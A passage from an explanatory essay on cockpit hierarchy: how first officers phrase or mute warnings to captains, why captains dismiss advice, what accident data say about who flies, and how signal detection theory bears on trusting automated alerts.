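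Status generalization is the sociological term for treating rank in one activity as evidence of ability in others. A first officer who thinks this way has an extra reason to doubt himself whenever the captain seems unworried. The theory also fits the observation that the same person defers to a captain but speaks firmly to someone junior, which timidity would not explain. However, the students in the experiment rated people on paper, so it cannot show how strong the effect is in a working cockpit.

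Fabre, Matton and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, asked 17 student pilots near the end of their training to decide whether to land or go around in 50 scenarios, which ranged from safe to extremely risky. The students first made the decisions alone. They then met a uniformed Air France captain who flew the Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service. He shook their hands, told them an invented story about a difficult landing he had made, and left the room.

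In the second round, each student made a private decision, learned the captain's choice, and then gave a final answer. The captain followed a script and chose to land in every scenario except the extremely risky ones. This design separates the effect of being paired with a captain from the effect of knowing his opinion.

| Risk of the landing | Students who landed when alone | Effect of the captain |
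|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 57% | Landings rose by 19%, before students knew his decision |
| High | 34% | Landings rose by 15%, after students learned that he would land |
| Extreme | 30% | Landings fell to 8% after he chose to go around |

Fabre and colleagues think that students took more chances in the moderately risky scenarios to look competent, and in the highly risky ones because they feared opposing the captain. At high risk, the students who rated his authority highest gave in most. They also took longer to decide against him than to agree with him. The fall in extremely risky landings shows that a captain's influence can be protective. Even so, most students insisted on landing at least once after the captain had chosen to go around.

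Fabre and her co-authors found no link between giving in and how trustworthy the students thought the captain was (a correlation of 0.109). But with only 17 people, that result is compatible with true correlations from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so trust could matter a good deal. The study therefore can't establish that students yielded to the captain's authority without trusting his judgment.

The experiment has other limits. All the students were men, and the gap between a trainee and an A380 captain is about as wide as any in commercial aviation, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to what a typical crew would show. The students always decided alone first, so practice or boredom could account for some of the change. *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (2020), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, describes the scenarios as pictures of a flight display,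 so no student had to interrupt a captain during a landing.

### From command to hint

A first officer who decides to speak still has to decide how direct to be. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 pilots from three US airlines written descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake. In one, the aircraft is heading for a storm that shows on the weather radar. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say, and the researchers sorted the requests into six forms, listed here from most to least direct.

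| Form | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Tells the other pilot what to do |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Appeals to a duty the crew share |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Proposes a joint action |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Asks for a decision |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Gives an opinion about what would be best |
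| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Points to a problem and leaves the remedy open |

About a fifth of the answers concerned something the speaker would do himself, such as calling the controller. In these, captains announced what they were going to do 91 percent of the time, while first officers asked permission 57 percent of the time.

Captains mostly made requests as commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Commands rose from 47 percent of captains' requests when the risk was low to 63 percent when it was high. First officers also became more direct as risk increased. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, the project's final report to NASA, Fischer reports that commands, obligation statements and suggestions together made up 24 percent of first officers' requests in low-risk incidents and 47 percent in high-risk ones. Even at high risk, though, hints remained the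 most common single form of request among first officers.

The instructions described each problem and the pilot's goal, such as keeping the aircraft out of the storm. First officers who hinted could hardly have been unsure of the danger, so they were probably being polite.

In low-risk incidents, first officers were more direct about a captain's serious blunders than about his minor slips. But in high-risk incidents, they were less direct when the mistake would embarrass him.

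Another 376 pilots, from three European countries, did the same exercise. Fischer and Orasanu expected a wider gap between captains and first officers than among the Americans, because earlier attitude surveys had suggested that European cockpits were more hierarchical. The gap was narrower, because European first officers gave more commands than their American counterparts and European captains hinted more. In one European group, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Pilots' beliefs about hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to how they would phrase a warning. In a comparison that included 31 American women, rank predicted directness and gender did not, although the women gave reasons for their requests more often.

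All of these answers were written without time pressure and covered only the first thing a pilot would say. A first officer who opens with a hint may speak more plainly if the captain does not react.

### Whether hints work

The linguist Charlotte Linde published an influential analysis of mitigated speech in 1988. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* reports that Linde found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when the wording was indirect. It offers two explanations. A captain may hear a hint as only a remark about the weather and miss the request behind it, or he may understand the request but mistake the speaker's politeness for indecision.

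Linde's finding does not prove that the wording caused the captains' inaction. First officers probably hint more when a matter is less urgent or they are less sure of it, and captains would then have good reason to act on fewer hints.

Fischer and Orasanu asked 31 captains to imagine that they had just made the mistakes in eight incidents, and to rate how well each form of correction from a first officer would get them to act. The captains rated obligation statements, preferences and hints above commands. They rated direct forms higher when the risk was high, but still put obligation statements above commands. They also rated a request as more effective, and no less direct, when the first officer gave a reason for it.

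These ratings overstate how well polite wording works, because the researchers defined an effective correction as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". A command that the captain obeyed but resented would be rated lower. The captains were also predicting their own behavior, and few people expect to ignore good advice because it was only hinted at.

Still, the objection to blunt challenges has some support. Milanovich and colleagues argue that a superior may take a subordinate's assertiveness as a breach of their relationship and pay less attention to what the subordinate is saying. They cite a case in which assertiveness increased hostility. If this happens often, training juniors to be more assertive will have limited value unless captains learn to expect it.

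Much of the disagreement arises because "hint" covers many kinds of remark. A hint is likely to work when the captain accepts the fact it states and that fact has only one obvious remedy. Many of the hints in the study were of this kind, such as "Clearance was to 9000!" or "I show you 15 kts slow." A captain who accepts that he has climbed past 9,000 feet, or is 15 knots too slow, knows at once what to do. But a captain can agree with the remark that the storm on the radar looks nasty and still fly on.

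An obligation statement with a reason, such as "We're heading into that storm, we need to turn right," avoids most of these difficulties because it names the problem and the action without giving the captain an order. Captains rated this form highly, but first officers used obligation statements for only 4 percent of their requests when risk was low and 16 percent when it was high.

### Concerns that people partly withhold

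Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *The sounds of safety silence*, use the term "muted safety voice" to describe how a person can speak up about a hazard while still holding back. They distinguished five types of safety voice and, in a laboratory experiment with 404 participants, measured how much people who were concerned about a hazard used each type as it developed, so a participant could count as partly silent while talking about the danger.

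Noort and colleagues tried to get people to say more by making the hazard more obvious, clarifying responsibilities and encouraging them to speak. These measures helped only at certain stages of the hazard, and only with speech that conveyed what people knew. They also depended on the person already being concerned, so encouragement does little good if he has not noticed the danger.

Partial silence is easy to miss in a cockpit transcript. If a first officer mentions the ice but doesn't say he thinks the aircraft should not take off, a reader of the transcript would count him as speaking up, though he might well say later, if asked, that he had kept quiet.

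### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed into the Potomac River just after takeoff from Washington National Airport. Ground staff had de-iced the aircraft, but it then waited 45 minutes for takeoff clearance. Snow and ice had built up on it, and a frozen indicator was giving the crew a false reading of engine power. The captain had little experience of winter flying. Fischer's earlier report includes several of the first officer's remarks from the accident investigation, and the scale of directness shows how they changed.

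| Moment | The first officer's remark | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for clearance | Points out ice and icicles, apparently on another aircraft | Hint |
| After a long wait | Calls de-icing "a losing battle" that gives a false feeling of security | Hint |
| Around the time of the clearance | "Let's check those tops again since we've been sitting here awhile" | Crew suggestion with a reason |
| Takeoff roll | "That don't seem right, does it?" | Hint, put as a question |
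| Three seconds later | "Ah, that's not right" | Hint, put as a flat statement |
| After the captain disagrees | "Naw, I don't think that's right", then "Ah, maybe it is" | Hint, then a retraction |

The first officer did more than hint at a problem when he proposed checking the "tops", presumably of the wings. In a paper reprinted in the report, Fischer and Orasanu write that he only hinted and never said what he thought the crew should do, but on their own later scale this proposal was a crew suggestion with a reason attached. It was also a sensible precaution. The captain replied that he thought they would get to go in a minute, which addressed the first officer's point about the wait but not the one about the ice.

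The first officer was less direct during the takeoff roll, when the danger was greatest. He did not say which reading looked wrong or suggest stopping. The captain replied, "Yes, it is, there's 80," and soon called out 120. These were apparently airspeeds in knots, while the first officer was worried about the engines. The two men may have been talking about different instruments, a confusion that a specific warning would have cleared up.

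The indicator was giving misleading information, so the first officer may have hedged partly because he did not know what was wrong, and not only out of politeness. But a person can be unsure of the cause and still be clear about what to do. Saying "I can't explain these engine readings, we need to stop" would have admitted his doubt and told the captain what he wanted.

### First Air Flight 6560

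More explicit warnings can also fail, as they did on First Air Flight 6560 in 2011. The crew were approaching an airport in the Canadian Arctic when the relatively inexperienced first officer noticed that they were drifting off course. According to *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, he warned the captain repeatedly and suggested going around. The captain, who had flown in the region many times, believed that the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. He continued the approach, and the aircraft crashed, killing 12 people.

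A warning that the aircraft is off course is a hint on Fischer and Orasanu's scale, because it states a problem but not the remedy. Hints like this usually work, since the obvious response is to correct the course. Here it failed because the captain did not believe the aircraft was off course. He had his own explanation for what the instruments showed, and repeating the reading gave him no reason to abandon it. To change his mind, the first officer would have had to dispute that explanation or point to evidence that did not depend on the suspect instruments.

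The suggestion to go around was more direct because it named the action, but it still left the decision with the captain. Fabre explains in The Conversation that a crew is expected to go around once either pilot calls for it, whatever that pilot's rank. Under that rule, a call of "go around" would have obliged the captain to break off the approach, even if he still believed the instruments were wrong.

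## Why the person in charge dismisses a warning

The captain of First Air 6560 heard repeated warnings and continued his approach. Psychologists and accident investigators have suggested several reasons why someone in charge would do this. They may be absorbed in another task or committed to a plan. They may have too much faith in their own judgment or too little in the speaker's, or they may fear that giving way will make them look incompetent. Cockpit recordings seldom show which of these applied, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, laboratory experiments and comparisons across many accidents.

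### Attention to another task

A pilot flying an approach has little attention to spare for checking what a colleague says. Behrend and Dehais (2020), in *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, recorded the eye movements of 62 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Half were flying and half were monitoring, with captains and first officers split almost evenly between the two roles. At 700 feet on the approach to Munich, a cockpit display began to show a tailwind above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, while the controller kept reporting an acceptable wind.

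Below 200 feet, the monitoring pilots directed about 23 percent of their glances at the wind reading, and the flying pilots about 6 percent. A flying pilot also has to look for the runway at that height, so even a careful one would have had less information for judging a remark about the wind. The study does not show whether he would have listened to such a remark, because the researchers had told the other pilot in the cockpit to stay neutral and take no initiative.

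Flying the aircraft may also slow decisions. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) describes a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine when flying than when monitoring. In Munich, however, flying pilots decided about three seconds sooner than monitoring pilots, perhaps because a pilot with his hands on the controls can simply act.

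### Commitment to a plan

A captain can continue with a plan without deciding anything, but to change it he has to notice that conditions have changed, accept that his earlier decision no longer holds, and switch to a new set of actions.

The NTSB study covered 36 accidents and one incident involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990, including the Portland and Air Florida crashes. It included every case in which the board had conducted a major investigation and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Captains who were flying made 44 tactical decision errors, or faulty choices about what to do next. In 26 of these, the captain failed to act when he should have, and 16 of the 26 were failures to go around.

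These counts show that captains often kept to a failing plan, but they do not show why, because a captain who never noticed the problem would also have carried on. The NTSB said only that overconfidence or attachment to an earlier decision was "probably" relevant in the accidents where captains continued unstabilized approaches.

In the Munich experiment, just under half of the pilots went around, and nearly all of those decided below 200 feet, although the display had shown the excessive wind since 700 feet. Most pilots said afterward that they had put off the decision as long as possible to see whether the wind would drop. A captain can therefore agree with a warning and still postpone acting on it. To the first officer, this delay looks the same as being ignored, and near the ground it can have the same result.

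### Weight on advice

Laboratory researchers study how people respond to advice by asking for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. They measure the change as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a captain thinks there is enough fuel for 40 minutes, the flight engineer says 20, and the captain settles on 36. His weight on advice is (36 − 40) / (20 − 40), or 0.2. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the engineer, and 1 would mean he adopted the engineer's figure.

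For two people who are about equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is a good rule, because averaging lets some of their errors cancel out. Someone who knows more should give the other's estimate less weight, so a low weight doesn't by itself show that a captain is arrogant. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimizes expected squared error is *c*² / (*c*² + *a*²), where *c* is the captain's typical error and *a* is the adviser's. A captain whose typical error is half the flight engineer's should use a weight of 1 / (1 + 4), which is also 0.2.

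The measure suits quantities such as fuel or distance. It is less useful for a decision to land or go around, where the captain cannot choose an option between their own and the first officer's.

### Confidence that grows with power

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, tested whether feeling powerful makes people give less weight to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars from photographs. Each then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or, as a control, their recent meals. Finally, they saw another person's estimates and could revise their own.

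People who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. Those who had written about having power were more confident in their first estimates than the others, but no more accurate. Whether people had written about having or lacking power accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how much they used the advice, after adjusting for other factors.

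Another 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and received advice of varying quality from earlier participants. High-power students gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and low-power students gave it 0.25. The high-power students' final answers were off by $10,015 on average, and the low-power students' by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 9 times in 100, so this is weak evidence for the loss of accuracy claimed in the paper's title.

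The effect was also small among people with real jobs. See and colleagues asked 208 incoming business students to rate their power at work, and asked the students' co-workers how readily the students took advice. The correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. The relationship became statistically significant, at −0.12 on a standardized scale, only after adjusting for gender, how long the co-workers had known the student, and whether they considered the student a good leader.

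*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used the same kind of writing exercise but also varied the quality of the adviser. It reported how often people ignored the advice completely.

| Experiment | Adviser | Ignored by high-power people | Ignored by low-power people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 students guess people's weight | A random earlier participant | 66% | 26% |
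| 132 students value jars of coins | No practice | 68% | 23% |
| | Ten practice rounds with feedback | 76% | 9% |
| 199 students guess people's weight | Average performer | 53% | 31% |
| | Top 5 percent | 56% | 7% |

People with little power listened more to the better advisers, while people with a lot of power ignored good and mediocre advisers at about the same rate. Failing to distinguish between advisers is more troubling than simply giving advice little weight, because someone who discounts all advice equally loses the most when the adviser is right.

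The size of these effects is hard to believe. In the coin experiment, participants with low power gave advice an average weight of 0.63, while those with high power gave it 0.14, a gap of 0.49. See and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 using a very similar task and the same kind of writing exercise. Tost and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, which should have encouraged them all to use good advice. Harvard University later found that Tost's coauthor Gino had committed research misconduct involving four other papers, but she denies it. Both sets of experiments found that power reduces advice-taking, but the smaller result is a safer guide to how much until an independent team repeats the larger one.

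Only See and colleagues' workplace survey covered people with real authority over others. In the experiments, the high-power participants had spent a few minutes writing about a time they had power, which differs from holding it for years and being responsible for the outcome, as a captain is. Before running their experiments, See and colleagues acknowledged that power might instead make people more willing to use advice that serves their goals, because it helps them concentrate on those goals. In their last experiment, Tost and colleagues found that powerful people gave experts more weight than novices once they had been led to feel cooperative toward their advisers. The effect of rank may therefore depend on how a captain understands the relationship with an adviser.

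Power can also reduce the number of warnings a leader hears. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader formally held the position, as a captain does.

### The speaker's rank and wording

A captain who cannot check a warning himself has to judge it partly by who gives it. It is tempting to go by rank, because the higher-ranking pilot usually has more experience. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* attributes the First Air captain's decision to the halo effect, in which one characteristic of a person, here the first officer's inexperience, influences how others judge everything else about them.

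The captain was right that he knew the Arctic better, but he could not tell from experience whether the aircraft was drifting off course at that moment. A junior crew member can often read an instrument as well as anyone, even if he is less able to say how to respond to the reading.

The same article describes a false-consensus bias, in which people overestimate how many others agree with them. People at the top of a hierarchy are especially prone to it because they hear little criticism. A captain with this bias may take silence in the cockpit as approval of his plan and treat one hesitant objection as a minor exception.

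A softly worded warning is easier to dismiss. Tost and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave more weight to advisers who sounded confident. This is reasonable only to a point, because See and colleagues note that confidence correlates positively with accuracy, but often weakly. The correlation is probably weaker still in a cockpit, where first officers use mitigated speech even about dangers they are sure of.

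Captains should find it easier to interpret warnings from first officers they know. After several flights together, a captain may have learned that "we're a little slow" is the strongest warning a particular first officer ever gives. In 7 of the 16 cases (44 percent) where the NTSB could establish how long the crew had been paired, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. The board estimated from scheduling data at four airlines that this is true of only about 3 to 11 percent of ordinary flights. Familiar crews also made fewer serious errors in a NASA simulator study. But familiarity improves teamwork in many ways, so neither finding shows whether it helps captains interpret warnings.

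### Fear of looking incompetent

See and colleagues suggest that people in powerful positions may avoid advice because they think taking it shows weakness. In the workplace survey, however, people whose co-workers rated them as taking more advice also tended to get higher ratings as leaders, with a correlation of 0.57. The same co-workers gave both ratings, so general liking for a colleague could have raised both.

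Tost and colleagues found signs of rivalry between powerful people and expert advisers. When the adviser was a top performer, high-power participants scored 5.7 out of 7 on a measure of competitiveness, and low-power participants scored 4.3. There was no clear difference when the adviser was average. If captains react the same way, an obviously knowledgeable first officer could meet more resistance than a less knowledgeable one. This is speculative, because the participants were students estimating strangers' weights. Evidence from real cockpits would be hard to get, since captains are unlikely to admit that they refused advice to save face.

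### Flying and commanding at once

Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues point out in *Command and Control* (2018) that an airline crew is unusual because its leader regularly works the controls. Ship captains, control-center supervisors and military commanders generally do not, according to *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018), an account of the same research for the Flight Safety Foundation. When the captain flies, the person with the final say also has the least attention to spare, and the job of correcting the captain falls to a subordinate.

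Beveridge and colleagues screened 673 studies and found 18 that bore directly on who was flying. Sixteen of them linked this to at least one measure of performance, such as monitoring, situational awareness or decision-making. The researchers attribute the pattern to the workload of flying, the first officer's lesser experience and the difference in status. Whoever is flying also temporarily has some extra authority, so a first officer who challenges a flying captain has to overcome both that authority and the captain's rank. In one of the studies, monitoring pilots were more assertive about outside threats than about the flying pilot's mistakes.

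In 31 of the 37 accidents the NTSB studied, investigators found at least one failure to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. They found 70 such failures altogether, 54 of them by first officers, who are supposed to act as a check on the captain. In 53 of the 70, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

Investigators documented that crews failed to challenge 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, but only 11 of the 73 procedural ones. A forgotten checklist item has one correct remedy, whereas a captain's failure to go around is a matter of judgment. Such a failure also unfolds over many seconds, with no obvious moment to object, so a first officer may wait, hoping the captain will correct it. These were failures to warn rather than overrides, and the records did not show whether the monitoring pilots had missed the errors or had noticed them and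 kept quiet.

When the captain monitors while the first officer flies, the first officer has to give fewer warnings, because the captain can catch flying errors himself and order a correction. This does not necessarily make the captain a better listener. He still makes the larger decisions, such as whether to divert, and a first officer who objects to one has the same difficulty whoever is flying.

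Behrend and Dehais found some support for putting captains in the monitoring role. Monitoring captains called for a go-around significantly more often than monitoring first officers did, while the difference between ranks was not significant among flying pilots. But flying and monitoring pilots overall were equally likely to go around, and each combination of rank and role had only about 16 people. The experiment is better evidence that captains monitor well than that flying impairs their decisions.

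### Why accident shares need a comparison

The captain was flying in 30 of the NTSB's 37 cases, or 81 percent. That figure means little without knowing how often captains fly under similar conditions. If captains fly a share *b* of flights, and a share *s* of accidents happen while the captain is flying, then the accident rate with the captain flying is

(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ÷ (*b* / (1 − *b*))

times the rate with the first officer flying. With *s* at 0.81, the result is about 4.3 if captains fly half of all flights. If they fly 70 percent of them, it is only about 1.8.

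The board removed 22 cases in which circumstances might have put the captain at the controls, such as bad weather, errors made while taxiing, or a captain who took over partway through. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot flew half the time, the probability of 13 or more out of 15 would be about 1 in 270. Even so, the board declined to draw a conclusion.

The board also had reason to be cautious about blaming inexperience for the accidents. More than half of the first officers involved were in their first year in that job. However, when the board collected the records of 1,649 first officers who were flying on an ordinary day, those at one of the two major airlines had about as little experience in their aircraft as the accident group.

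Becker and Ayton's larger and more recent dataset, in which the captain was flying in 71 percent of 841 events, raises the same problem. If captains flew 70 percent of comparable flights, the two roles would be almost equally safe. Becker and Ayton used 30 wildlife strikes as a check, and these make a share that high unlikely. The captain was flying in 14 of them, which is compatible with a true share of roughly 30 to 64 percent. Even at 64 percent, the event rate with the captain flying would be about 1.4 times the rate with the first officer flying. But birds strike aircraft on easy flights as well as difficult ones, so if captains keep the difficult flights for themselves, the wildlife strikes may understate their share of those flights.

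Becker and Ayton also separated events that the crew could have prevented from those it could not. If flying impairs the captain's judgment or keeps the first officer from speaking up, the captain should have been flying in a high share of the preventable events and in about half of the others.

| Type of event | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, preventable | 149 | 30 | 83% |
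| Aircraft lost, not preventable | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Serious incident, preventable | 342 | 158 | 68% |
| Serious incident, not preventable | 33 | 15 | 69% |

The accidents that destroyed an aircraft or damaged it beyond repair fit this prediction well, but the serious incidents do not. In incidents that no crew could have prevented, it should hardly matter who was flying, yet the captain's share was 69 percent. Captains may fly more often when conditions are bad, or reports may be more likely to record who was flying when it was the captain. When reports did not say whether an event was preventable, Becker, who is an airline pilot, often judged this himself, although an independent expert agreed with every judgment he checked.

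Takeovers also inflate the captain's share. If a first officer bounced a landing and the captain took the controls and crashed, Becker and Ayton recorded the captain as flying. When they counted all such takeovers as first officers' flights instead, the captain's share fell from 71 to 58 percent, which is still more than half but a much smaller effect. They also cite an analysis by Boss of 50 US accidents between 1991 and 2010 that found no association.

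Having the captain fly probably adds some risk, though how much is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for the worst accidents. Some airline managers object that inexperienced first officers should not be given the controls in demanding conditions. Beveridge replied in an interview with PsyPost that a first officer who cannot be trusted to fly should not be trusted to supervise someone else's flying, which arguably takes more skill. This is a good argument, but a poor monitor does no harm while the captain flies well, whereas a first officer who lands badly leaves the captain only seconds to intervene. Orlady's early study of 245 incident reports, which Becker and Ayton summarize, found more landing incidents when the first officer was flying.

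### The case for the captain

Captains have good reasons to give some opinions more weight than others. They are usually more experienced, and Werfelman reports that they detect errors at a higher rate than first officers, though both make errors at similar rates. In the Munich simulator, captains chose to go around more often than first officers when the display showed an excessive tailwind. If a captain and first officer disagree and nothing else is known, the captain is more likely to be right.

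The captain has final legal responsibility for the flight, so he cannot excuse a bad decision by saying he followed a colleague's advice. He also has to sort through many remarks. In the accident transcripts that Noort and colleagues coded, about one speaking turn in seven raised a possible danger. A captain who stopped to debate each of these remarks would have less time to fly the aircraft or deal with the most urgent problem.

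*Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* argues that hierarchy has repeatedly proved valuable in emergencies. Its examples are the 2009 landing of US Airways 1549 on the Hudson River and Qantas 32 in 2010, whose crew managed 55 failures after an engine exploded. It contrasts these with the Air France flight from Rio to Paris that crashed with two first officers at the controls. The successful flights show that a crew with a clear leader can perform superbly, but the US Airways and Qantas captains were also highly skilled, so these cases do not show that hierarchy was the reason for the better outcomes.

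### Telling a reasonable dismissal from a biased one

It is fairer to judge a captain's decision to dismiss a warning by what he knew at the time and how he used that knowledge than by the outcome. Captains who ignore a sound warning usually avoid harm, and a captain who had good reasons to reject one may still have a bad outcome.

By the same kind of reasoning that applies to speaking up, acting on a warning is worthwhile when

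*q* × *H* > *K*

Here *q* is the probability, after hearing the warning, that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that acting would avert, and *K* is the downside of acting, including any new risk. If a captain thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is heading for a hillside, he should climb away if a crash would be at least 1,000 times as bad as flying another approach. Shutting down an engine soon after takeoff has a much higher *K*, so he can reasonably demand stronger evidence first. In both cases, checking an instrument or asking "What are you seeing?" takes only a few seconds, so dismissing a warning without checking, when there is time to check, is harder to defend than rejecting it after a check.

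Bias should also show up as a pattern across many decisions. A captain who filters well responds more often to true warnings than false ones, and more to well-informed colleagues than poorly informed ones. Rank bias would appear as different responses to the same evidence depending on the presenter's rank. Researchers could test for both in a simulator by giving captains identical warnings, some true and some false, from a first officer and from another captain with the same view of the instruments. Tost and colleagues' high-power participants would not have met the standard for filtering well, since they treated good and mediocre advisers alike.

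On a single flight, the captain's response to a repeated warning is the best evidence of why he or she dismissed the first one. A reasonable captain in the First Air cockpit might have dismissed the first warning because he thought the magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments, but further warnings gave him reason to check this before descending further.

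## How people decide whether to believe an automated alert

A captain who doubts a first officer's warning can ask what the officer sees. Most automated alerts come without an explanation, so people have to judge them by how often earlier alerts were right and by what other instruments show. A repeated alarm is also less informative than a repeated warning from a first officer, because the officer may have looked again, while the alarm may only reflect the same faulty sensor.

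### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyze such judgments. It assumes that at any moment a danger is either present or absent, and that a detector either sounds an alert or stays silent. An alert is a hit if there is a danger and a false alarm if there isn't. Silence is a miss if there is a danger and a correct rejection if there isn't. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of dangers that set off an alert. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe moments when the detector sounds an alert.

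As Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, explain, the theory measures a detector's accuracy separately from its bias toward or against sounding an alert. It applies equally to a person, a machine or the two working together. The usual measure of accuracy is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the detector is guessing. Better sensors raise *d′*, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for another.

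Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) built an alarm with a *d′* of 1.09 for a series of experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. The middle row below shows the threshold they used. The other rows show what the same detector would do at two other thresholds, assuming its readings follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangers that set off the alarm | Safe moments that set off the alarm |
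|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 70% |
| As used | 80% | 40% |
| Higher | 43% | 10% |

Raising the threshold would remove three-quarters of the false alarms, but the alarm would then miss more than half the dangers. If a miss could kill everyone on board and a false alarm wastes a few minutes, designers have good reason to choose a low threshold.

A low threshold also gives people more time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a trade-off for systems that warn drivers of a collision. The earlier the alert, the better the driver's chance of avoiding the hazard, but the more likely the hazard would have gone away without any action. Terrain warnings in aircraft involve the same trade-off, because a system that waited until a collision was certain would leave the crew no room to climb.

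### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

The person who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is its positive predictive value. This depends on the detector and also on the base rate, *p*, which is how often the danger occurs at all:

positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The top line is the probability of a true alert. The bottom line adds the probability of a false one.

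Suppose a danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and an excellent detector catches 99 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm in only 1 percent of safe checks. In a million checks, there will be 100 dangers, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also raise false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe checks. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts will be true, a positive predictive value of just under 1 percent.

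The detector is still informative, because an alert raises the probability of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and silence lowers it to about 1 in a million. False alarms outnumber true ones only because safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones. To make half the alerts true, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 without missing any more real dangers.

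*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this argument to driving, where collisions are rare and sensors are imperfect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) likewise points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low predictive value. A long run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a detector is broken.

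### When to act on an alert that is probably false

An alert calls for the same weighing as a colleague's warning, with the probability of danger on one side and the price of acting on the other. Let *q* be the probability of danger after the alert, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the cost of ignoring a true alert. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C* and ignoring the alert one of *qM*, so acting is the better choice when

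*q* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If ignoring a true alert is a thousand times as harmful as acting needlessly, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The detector in the example has a predictive value of 0.98 percent, almost ten times that, so the operator should act on every alert even though 99 percent of them are false. Acting on all 10,098 alerts leads to a total loss of 9,999*C*, compared with 99 × 1,000*C*, or 99,000*C*, for ignoring them all.

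The answer depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs, *M* and *C*. In this example, heeding the alerts and ignoring them are equally good when *M* is 101 times *C*. If the ratio is lower, the operator would do better to ignore the alerts.

A designer can use the same reasoning to set the threshold. If a machine is to act alone, it should respond when its reading is at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C* / *M*)

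times as likely in danger as in safety. A rarer danger raises this figure and a costlier miss lowers it. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *M* at 1,000*C*, the reading should be about ten times as likely in danger as in safety.

### The operator as a second detector

In most cockpits and control rooms, a person hears the alert and decides whether to believe it. Sorkin and Woods (1985) modeled this in *Systems with Human Monitors* as two detectors in a row. The machine applies its threshold to the sensor data. If it sounds an alert, the operator may examine the data as well and apply a second threshold before acting.

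Designers usually set an alarm's threshold by looking at the alarm's own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results for the machine and operator together, because the operator's way of monitoring depends on how the machine behaves. Suppose a sensitive alarm catches 99 percent of dangers but sounds so often that a busy operator investigates only half of its alerts, chosen more or less at random. Together they catch about 50 percent of the dangers. If a stricter alarm catches only 90 percent but sounds rarely enough for the operator to investigate every alert, together they catch 90 percent.

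Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, conclude from the model that a person with an automated monitor may outperform a person without one only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This is a reason to be wary of very low alert thresholds even when a miss would be catastrophic. The rule for acting shows how an operator should handle many doubtful alerts, but a tired operator with other work may not follow it.

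An operator's check on an alarm is valuable only if the operator has information that the machine lacks. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the operator and the machine receive partly correlated data, so they tend to be wrong at the same time. An operator who checks an alarm against a gauge fed by the same sensor learns little, while a colleague who looks out of the window can confirm it much better.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

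People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues report that in Getty's experiment, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 percent of warnings were true but slowed down markedly when only 25 percent were.

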